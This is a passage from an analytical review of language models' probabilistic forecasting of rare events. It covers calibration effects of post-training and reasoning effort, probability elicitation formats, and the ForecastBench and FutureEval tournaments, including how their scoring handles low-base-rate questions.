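Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ran such a test on US census data. They gave language models ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so even an ideal forecaster would often be unsure. The researchers read the token probabilities of two lettered answers and averaged them over both orders of the options. They also asked directly for a number between 0 and 1. The test covered 160,000 people and eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with these expected calibration errors:

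| Model | Lettered answers, base | Lettered answers, tuned | Number, base | Number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
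| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With lettered answers, the tuned model was worse calibrated in six of the eight pairs. The base models were also poorly calibrated, but their probabilities clustered around 50%, whereas the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. Both versions ranked people by income equally well, with an AUC of 0.86, so tuning had changed the scale of the probabilities without adding or removing much information.

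Tuned models gave extreme probabilities even when they had little information. Cruz and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B predict income from between two and ten facts about each person. Place of birth and race alone can't justify confident predictions of income. The standard deviation of the base model's probabilities stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, while the tuned model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally improves the probabilities that models write as numbers. Their income results don't support this, since the tuned model did better than the untuned one in four pairs and worse in the other four. In predicting whether someone has a job, the tuned model did better in five pairs, worse in two and the same in one.

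These results are not direct evidence about rare events, because about 37% of the people in the income task earned more than $50,000. But we can apply the two patterns to an outcome with a base rate of 2%. A model that gives everyone 45% would have an excess log score of 0.50, while one that gives everyone 0.1% would have 0.04. Pushing probabilities toward zero can therefore improve the average score on rare events, even though an insurer who relied on the 0.1% would charge a twentieth of the right price. The advantage disappears if the model wrongly gives 99.9% to about 7% of the people. This is a real danger, because the tuned Gemma models confidently predicted a high income for everybody.

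The study's method for reading the probabilities a model writes is also too coarse for rare events. The researchers started the answer with "0." and took the next two tokens. If a model writes one digit per token, this gives a whole percentage, so 0.1% and 0.4% can each be recorded only as 0% or 1%.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested tuned models on 31 datasets from areas such as finance, medicine and transport. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. On many tasks, the probabilities were too high or too low across their whole range instead of too extreme at both ends. The models often ranked cases reasonably well but misjudged how common the outcome was.

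For rare outcomes, forecasts that are too high or too low on average could matter more than extremising. If 2% of loans default and a model's forecasts average 20%, the model overestimates the risk tenfold on average, although it may still identify the riskiest borrowers. Ren and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results can't show whether post-training causes this error.

### Four versions of Llama 3.1

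Merrill and colleagues tested post-training and size together on the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They had all four models forecast the same 100 newly generated epidemic series. As in their earlier series, cases grow almost exponentially until an intervention makes them fall.

Base models often ignore requests for a set of quantiles, so the researchers used numeric continuation instead. They gave each model 60 days of case numbers as plain text, with no instructions, and let it continue the list. Each model did this ten times per series, and the spread of the ten continuations served as its forecast. The CRPS after 210 days, where lower is better, depends heavily on how one averages it over the series:

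| Average | 70B base | 70B instruct | 405B base | 405B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 190 | 230 | 680 | 23,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| Plain mean | 26,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^19 | 3.9 × 10^54 |

Merrill and colleagues' main result is a trimmed mean that leaves out the most extreme tenth of the scores. Post-training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the 70B model and on 63% for the 405B model. After 16 days, no series was that much worse for either model, but after 90 days the shares were 27% for the 70B model and 51% for the 405B model.

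The plain means don't measure typical performance. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so a score of 10^54 cases can't correspond to any possible epidemic. The score is this large because a model that keeps extending exponential growth writes longer and longer numbers, and each extra digit multiplies the error by ten. One such series could account for the entire average, and replacing it could change the result by dozens of powers of ten.

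Trimming doesn't fully solve this. A trimmed mean of 3.6 × 10^16 is still more than four million times the world's population, so the 500-billion-fold increase at 405B doesn't show the typical damage either. The medians are more informative. Post-training worsened the median score only slightly at 70B, where it rose by about a fifth, but greatly at 405B, where it rose 34-fold.

The shares of 41% and 63% are hard to interpret on their own because Merrill and colleagues don't report how many series became ten times better, and with only ten continuations per series, chance could produce large changes in both directions. But chance can't explain the overall pattern. A test based on the direction and rank of the changes, which a few huge scores can't dominate, gave p-values below 0.001 at both sizes.

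The sampling settings may have exaggerated the difference between base and instruct models. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely, and then kept only enough of the top tokens at each step to cover 90% of the probability. In a two-way choice, these settings remove any option that the model gives a probability below about 15%. Suppose the next digit decides whether cases keep growing or turn down. A model that gives the downturn a 20% probability would produce it in about 15% of continuations, but a model that gives it 5% would never produce it. A moderate reduction in the probability of a downturn could therefore eliminate downturns from the continuations.

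The experiment included a control of 100 series that grow in a straight line and never crash. On these series, post-training raised the trimmed mean by 20% at 70B and had no effect at 405B. This rules out a general failure to continue lists of numbers, but the control series lack both the rapid growth and the crash, so we can't tell from them which of the two post-training makes harder to forecast.

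The larger model made worse forecasts even without post-training. From the 70B to the 405B base model, the median rose from 190 to 680 and the trimmed mean rose about 22-fold. Post-training therefore can't fully explain why more capable models score poorly on such series, although two model sizes from one developer are limited evidence about the effect of scale.

An earlier study by Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), used the same method on more ordinary data. Language models continued eight real series, including monthly airline passengers. Among base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families, forecasts improved as MMLU scores rose. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically did much worse than the base versions on both CRPS and log score, but larger chat models still tended to beat smaller ones.

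GPT-4 also had a worse CRPS than GPT-3, but Gruver and colleagues explain that GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens differently, so they couldn't feed it one digit at a time as they had with GPT-3. The LLaMA-2 pairs are better evidence. Together with the Llama 3.1 results, they suggest that post-training harms numeric continuation on several kinds of series, while greater size helps on ordinary series but hurts on series whose growth breaks off.

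### Which effects belong to post-training

The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments that change the reward and hold the starting model fixed. Leng and colleagues took this approach, as did *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which tested a range of rewards on three small models. Rewards based on the Brier score gave good calibration, while those based mainly on correctness left the models overconfident. Reinforcement learning can also improve forecasts of real events. The forecasting model in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reduced its calibration error from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price. Common rewards therefore cause overconfidence, and developers could avoid at least part of it.

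It is harder to say which part of ordinary post-training causes the damage. Merrill and colleagues note that "instruct" covers RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on answer formats, and that Meta doesn't release the intermediate versions. Instruct models also normally receive questions in a chat format, so giving them a bare list of numbers may put them at a disadvantage that has little to do with their probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not apply to forecasts stated as quantiles, the format they used to test the 29 released models.

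Outsiders can't compare most commercial models with their base models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found calibration errors between 0.27 and 0.62 in the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on judgements about humour and emotion in text. These errors are large, but without the base models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of them post-training caused.

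The argument that post-training makes small probabilities too small therefore depends on the reweighting formula and on the extreme token probabilities that Cruz and colleagues found for fairly common outcomes. A direct test would score a model's token probabilities and written probabilities after each stage of its training, on several thousand yes-or-no events with base rates below 5%. Some suitable models already exist, since Leng and colleagues used public versions of Llama 3 8B from before and after RLHF.

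## Longer reasoning and the way the probability is asked for

A model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and many have a setting, called reasoning effort or a thinking budget, that controls the chain's length. Users choose this setting and the format in which they ask for a probability. Either choice could change forecasts of rare events without any change to the model itself.

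### How reasoning could change a small probability

Suppose about one bank in 1,000 fails in a typical year, and someone asks a model whether a particular bank will fail this year. A model that reasons before answering can recall this base rate, start near 0.1% and adjust for what it knows about the bank. Some forecasting prompts include instructions to do this, such as one in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) that tells the model to begin with how often similar events occur.

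Reasoning can also lead a model to settle on a single story, such as one in which depositors leave, the bank sells bonds at a loss, and a rescuer backs out. If a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about an 8% chance. The model could give a much higher number if it bases its estimate only on each step being plausible.

Committing to an answer early can also push the probability of a rare event too low. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a process they call hypothesis lock-in, in which a model settles on an answer in its first few tokens. Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the reasoning mostly supports that answer. Confidence rises as the reasoning gets longer, but the chance of being right stays the same. For a rare event, the first answer will usually be "no".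 If 2% of events happen and the model always settles on "no", it is right 98% of the time. If longer reasoning raises its confidence from 98% to 99.9%, its implied probability for the event falls twentyfold, from 2% to 0.1%, but the expected calibration error would barely rise.

The paper's own test of lock-in is weak. It used 47 trick questions, and the results across thinking budgets come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, whereas lock-in should have made it rise. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The two results can't both be right, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

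### KalshiBench and its probability scale

People often cite a result from KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi, as evidence against reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 of these questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The expected calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Nel concluded that reasoning made calibration worse.

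The reliability table, which groups forecasts by their stated probability, suggests instead that GPT-5.2 may have been reporting confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". Nel asked each model for a "yes" or "no" and then for a number from 0 to 100 giving its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%, but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one number below 50. If it was reporting confidence in its own answer, "no" with a 95 meant a 5% chance of the event.

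The scoring treated that 95 as a 95% chance that the event would happen. For GPT-5.2, the "accuracy" column in the reliability table implies 121 successes, which is the number of questions that resolved "yes". The model got 196 answers right, or 65%. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so a model that reported confidence in its own answers would look very overconfident under this scoring.

This is an inference from the published tables, and the models' individual responses would be needed to confirm it. But three of the other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree:

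| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points | 27.7% |

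The problem doesn't affect the last two columns, because they treat both a 5 and a 95 as 95% confidence and check the model's answer against the outcome. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 27.7% of the time, so it was still badly overconfident, though no longer the worst of the five. Because it answered "no" to most questions, its overconfidence is also rough evidence that it gave too little probability to events it considered unlikely.

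The three models that Nel describes as using enhanced or extended reasoning have the highest error rates in the last column. This fits the claim that reasoning causes overconfidence, but the five models each come from a different company and differ in many other ways. Nel also asked all five to write out their reasoning before answering, and did not test any of them with reasoning both on and off.

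Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have used the scale as intended, so its low forecasts are worth checking. It gave probabilities below 10% to 36 events, with an average of 5.4%. Seven of them (19.4%) happened, when the forecasts implied about two. If the events were independent and the forecasts correct, seven or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The true rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 36%, so the forecasts could have been too low by a factor of 1.5 to almost 7. The events also came from a set of questions where 40% resolved "yes", so the result may not apply to events with low base rates, such as bank failures.

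*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports calibration errors of 0.05 or less for strong models on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sports. These better results on questions from the same market are another reason to distrust the largest errors. Researchers can also reduce the risk of confusion about the scale by defining its endpoints. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) states that 0 means an event that never happens and 100 means one that always happens.

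### Comparisons of more and less reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for reasoning. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy does not fully explain this result. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.209 against 0.246), even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 64%).

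Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. When they removed these from the reasoning, calibration became much worse, which supports the idea that reasoning can counter premature commitment. However, the two models in most pairs also differed in training. The exception is Qwen3, which can answer with thinking on or off, but its published figures with thinking on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every measure in the main tables, so one set is probably a copying error.

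The study also measured models' confidence in their own answers, and one of the reasoning models rarely gave less than 55%. The study therefore provides almost no information about how models use probabilities such as 2%.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that raising the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash made its ratings more overconfident. They asked models to rate how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, using four labels from "low" to "very high". The best model without web search chose the right label 48.7% of the time, and the best with search did so 89.3% of the time. Because a search can find the report a statement came from, including its label, this comparison may exaggerate how much search would help with a real forecast. The test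 also measures agreement with experts, not how often events happen.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, in one subject area, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised o3-mini's calibration error by seven percentage points and Claude's by two. It also reports that deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong at every level of effort. But that analysis selects questions by outcome, a problem similar to the forecaster's dilemma. On questions a model always gets wrong, any increase in confidence looks like a mistake, even if becoming more confident helps on the questions it gets right.

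Longer reasoning can make answers worse as well as more confident. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested when this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, then given up to five irrelevant statements, some about probabilities, before being asked how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. In a second test, the researchers didn't control the length of the reasoning. They drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so this second test doesn't prove that the extra length caused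 the errors.

In the experiment closest to forecasting, models predicted grades from several pieces of information. With more reasoning, some models shifted from reasonable prior expectations to details that seemed relevant but weren't. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. If forecasts of rare events work the same way, a long analysis could lead a model away from a good base rate, and examples of similar cases with their outcomes might correct this. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning hardly reduced performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models did worse. Evidence that larger models forecast worse therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that longer reasoning also harms forecasts.

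For estimates of quantities, a model's effort setting seems to matter less than which model is used. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models for statistics such as the share of Americans with a health condition, each with a 95% interval. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't make them contain the true value significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

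The models also tended to guess low on health questions, where their median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%. Guessing low makes them look accurate on rare conditions. When the true figure was below 20%, the models came closer than a fixed guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases. But a guess of 25% would pass that test every time, even for a condition that affects one person in 1,000.

There is less evidence on future events. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. When the model just thought and searched the web, its Brier score was markedly worse at low effort than at higher effort. When it had to break each question into parts, its score varied much less with effort. Some reasoning seems to help, but 90 questions are far too few to check probabilities near 1%.

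Merrill and colleagues also examined whether reasoning caused the inverse scaling in their game. At the furthest horizon, the correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.42 among all 28 models in this comparison. Among the 11 that reason by default, it was −0.56 (not statistically significant, p = 0.073). With so few models, the difference between these correlations could easily be chance. The correlation was also strongly negative (−0.79) among six models that can reason but had reasoning switched off. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on reasoning, though comparing different models can't show whether reasoning makes it stronger.

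A better test changes the setting and keeps the model the same. Merrill and colleagues did this on 300 measles series with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Without extended thinking, their average CRPS was between about 520 and 630 cases at the long horizons. Switching it on changed the scores as follows, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Model | 16 weeks ahead | 20 weeks ahead |
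|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −22.4 | +5.2 |

The largest change is about 4%. Thinking helped GPT-5.1 more at eight and twelve weeks, improving its score by about 44. These prompts named the disease, and none of the three models had made the very large overshoots that dominated some other models' measles averages. The test therefore doesn't show whether reasoning would prevent those overshoots or make them worse.

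### Percentages, frequencies and words

People often neglect base rates when they see percentages and do better with frequencies, such as 100 people in 10,000. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this also holds for language models. In one problem, a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the condition is

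(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

The models made only small errors when the problems used percentages, so switching to frequencies could not improve their answers much. However, these problems supply the base rate, which a forecaster usually has to find.

Format mattered more when the numbers were part of a written story. In a pilot with only four problems per format, GPT-4o mini was wrong by an average of 11 percentage points when it gave one estimate and 19 when it gave five. When it had to commit to one estimate before listing five others in ascending order, the error fell to 7. In a larger follow-up, asking models to attach weights to their estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points, mostly because the request made the estimates themselves worse. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. An error of 2.75 points is larger than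 the entire probability of a 2% event, though it hardly matters for an event with a 50% chance.

On the tabulated problems, asking for several estimates increased the error of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about one point and slightly reduced that of GPT-6.1 Sol.

The method used to combine estimates makes a larger relative difference when probabilities are low. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a man who photographs birds drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% as a single answer, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% as a set of five estimates, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average of the five is 1.9%, the simple average is 2.3%, and the weighted geometric mean is about 1.5%.

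Asking about related events together can also change the answers. The chance that someone is both a truck driver and a club member can't exceed the chance that they are a truck driver. Jhang subtracted the second probability from the first, so a positive result is a contradiction. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both low and high reasoning effort), the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model answered the questions in separate conversations than when it answered them together. For compound risks with a chance of a few percent, it makes sense to request the component probabilities in the same prompt and check them for contradictions.

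Some formats can't express a rare event's probability precisely. Yoon and colleagues gave models ten bins, the lowest covering 0 to 10%. Verbal phrases are even less precise. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026) asked nine models to describe simulated predictions with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving the models the most likely probability directly didn't solve this. The lowest probability tested was 5%, so the test can't show whether models would choose different phrases for 1% and 0.01%.

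Odds such as "1 in 2,000" might make small differences easier to express, but there appears to be no published comparison of odds and percentages for language-model forecasts of rare events. Percentages with decimals can express the same values, so a fair comparison would have to allow decimals.

Narrative prompts affect forecasts of real events too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), two Claude Sonnet models given a narrative prompt assigned about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The models were underconfident, so a narrative format doesn't always cause overconfidence. If they were also underconfident about unlikely events, they would assign those events probabilities that were too high.

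### Quantiles and whole distributions

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can ask for an interval, several quantiles or the parameters of a complete distribution. Models give overconfident intervals in several settings. Hobor and colleagues found low coverage, and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports the same problem on questions that ask for a rough order of magnitude.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking for the answer in a different format would help. Its 178 questions concerned averages in groups of people, jobs or companies, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. In one format, models chose a type of distribution and its parameters. In another, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. Neither the format nor the level of reasoning effort made much difference for the models tested, o4-mini and GPT-4o.

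That result doesn't extend to the far tail, because even the quantile format stopped at 95%. Asking for parameters gives a probability for every value, but small mistakes can have enormous effects. For a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, the model has to give the logarithm of the median. The researchers warn in their prompt that entering 30 for a median of 30 dollars would put the median at about 10 trillion dollars.

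The same prompt gives a typical range of 0.2 to 1.0 for the spread parameter, σ. The 99% quantile of a lognormal distribution is e^(2.33σ) times the median, so in this range it is between 1.6 and about 10 times the median. A model that stayed within this range would assign a probability of at most about 1% to values more than ten times its median estimate, regardless of what information it had about the quantity.

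## Forecasting tournaments and low-base-rate questions

The best-known evidence on how well language models forecast comes from public tournaments, such as ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Entrants answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the outcome. Expert humans answer some of the questions too, and in both tournaments the best AI systems now score about as well as they do overall. The overall scores don't show how accurate these systems are when they give an event less than a 5% chance.

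### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which the organisers take from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and real data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The organisers build the question set ten days before forecasts are due, and the prompt includes the market price on that day.

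Entrants in different rounds face different questions, so the score has to allow for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that reconstructs the method from the public code, explains how this works for market questions. The benchmark takes the Brier score of each forecast and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. A forecaster who does exactly as well as the market gets an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score is better. The published figure is

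index = 100 × (1 − √(C + average adjusted score))

where C is the market's average Brier score, 0.077 in August 2026. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They made their forecasts once, in July 2024.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14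 and 0.16. A high p-value means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The institute considers parity a better fit for the results than an AI lead.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly test the ability to look up data and work out base rates. Much of the work in forecasting rare events is the same, so dataset questions may be at least as relevant to them.

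### FutureEval

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the project has three parts. A leaderboard compares AI models given the same prompt, developers can enter their own forecasting bots in a tournament every four months, and professional forecasters answer a subset of the tournament questions each season.

Ben Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Each question stayed open to them for an hour and a half. Ten professionals had three days to answer 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecast. On each question the score is

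100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and h is the professionals' probability. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

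A score of −20.03 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, although the questions also changed. Individual bots remain weaker than the team, and in the spring nine of the ten professionals beat all of them.

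On the same-prompt leaderboard, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at higher effort. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 0.004, but the comparisons share questions, so they aren't fully independent. Newer models didn't always do better. In spring 2026, OpenAI's o3 averaged 8.5 points against the other models, almost the same as the later GPT-5.2 at 8.6, while GPT-5.1 led with 11.3.

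### Objections to the parity claims

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the July announcement, objects to the age of the human baseline, since the superforecasters forecast once, in 2024, while developers keep improving their systems. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of this objection and says its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

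The difficulty adjustment is meant to make people and models comparable by measuring both by their margin over the market. But this assumes that the market's accuracy hasn't changed. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, a system needs more skill now to achieve the superforecasters' old margin, so the comparison understates AI performance, and if prices have become less accurate, it overstates it. The human sample is also small, with 57 resolved market questions. Dominus checked whether those 57 happened to be a favourable mix and found that correcting for this would barely change the superforecasters' margin.

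Published scores from different dates shouldn't be compared. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and the outcomes were the same. It fell because C, which depends on the whole pool of questions, rose by 37%.

Good Judgment's reply pointed to Metaculus, where the professionals had been winning by a large margin, but the spring results published in September showed that this lead had almost disappeared. The best way to fix an old baseline is to collect a new one, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It also planned questions that require quantile forecasts, which would let ForecastBench test upper tails for the first time. Good Judgment expects a single new round to become outdated too.

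Price copying is a more serious problem for anyone interested in rare events. Good Judgment noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting those prices unchanged, and the result puts the leaderboard in context:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
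| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Submitting the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the price. Even when given the price, they did worse than if they had used it as their forecast.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The post describes them as losing to the price they were given, which is slightly unfair because the adjusted score uses the price on the due date. That price is ten days more recent than the one in the prompt, and more accurate.

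Copying can't explain the top scores, though. Cassi's system scored almost six points more than a copier would. Its lead over the market is significant when tested alone, and so is the superforecasters' lead. Dominus argues that testing each alone is fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that models can add information to a price. It describes a system that was less accurate than liquid prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone.

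About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On such questions, a model that sees a price of 2% and answers 2% will be as well calibrated as the market, but its score won't show whether it could have estimated the risk without the price. Most rare risks have no market, so an engineer who asks about a particular dam can't supply a price. The runs without prices, in which the baseline models did so badly, are closer to that situation.

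The third objection is that most of the questions resolve soon. All the questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May. ForecastBench does ask about dates years away, but a system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it. The Cassi entry that Dominus analysed has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, so the July announcement can have covered only its forecasts for about the next two months. A preliminary leaderboard, based only on dataset questions, can show results after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did a month later.

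Organisers have little choice but to use short horizons, because a five-year test can only assess models that are five years old by the time it ends. But short horizons make rare events even harder to study. An event with a 5% chance of happening in a year has a chance of about 0.7% over 50 days, and it takes thousands of resolved questions to tell whether a forecast of 0.7% should have been 1.4%. Good short-range scores also may not carry over to longer ranges, as Merrill and colleagues found in the game and measles forecasts they collected.

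### How an average can improve without the low end

Suppose a test has 800 ordinary questions and 200 about rare events, each with a true chance of 3%. An older model has an average Brier score of 0.18 on the ordinary questions and correctly says 3% on the rare ones. A newer model improves to 0.16 on the ordinary questions but says 0.3% on the rare ones, which is too low by a factor of ten. These are their expected scores:

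| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, if it said 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.1800 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Rare events | 0.0291 | 0.0298 | 0.0291 |
| All questions | 0.1498 | 0.1340 | 0.1338 |

The newer model is clearly better overall, and anyone who saw only the last row would conclude its forecasts had improved. Its gain on the ordinary questions is about a hundred times larger than its loss on the rare ones. Correcting the tenfold error would improve the average by only 0.0002, too little to see on a leaderboard.

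FutureEval's logarithmic score penalizes such errors much more, but FutureEval has few questions. If the professionals give an event 4% and the bot team gives it 1%, the bot team gains 3 points when the event doesn't happen. When it does happen, the bot team loses 139 points, which lowers its average over 99 questions by 1.4 points, more than the whole gap in spring 2026.

Now suppose the bot team does this on 20 of the 99 questions and the professionals' 4% is right each time. If the events are independent, there is a 44% chance that none of them happens, in which case the error raises the bot team's average by 0.6. A near tie over one season could therefore occur whether the bots estimate rare events well or seriously underestimate them.

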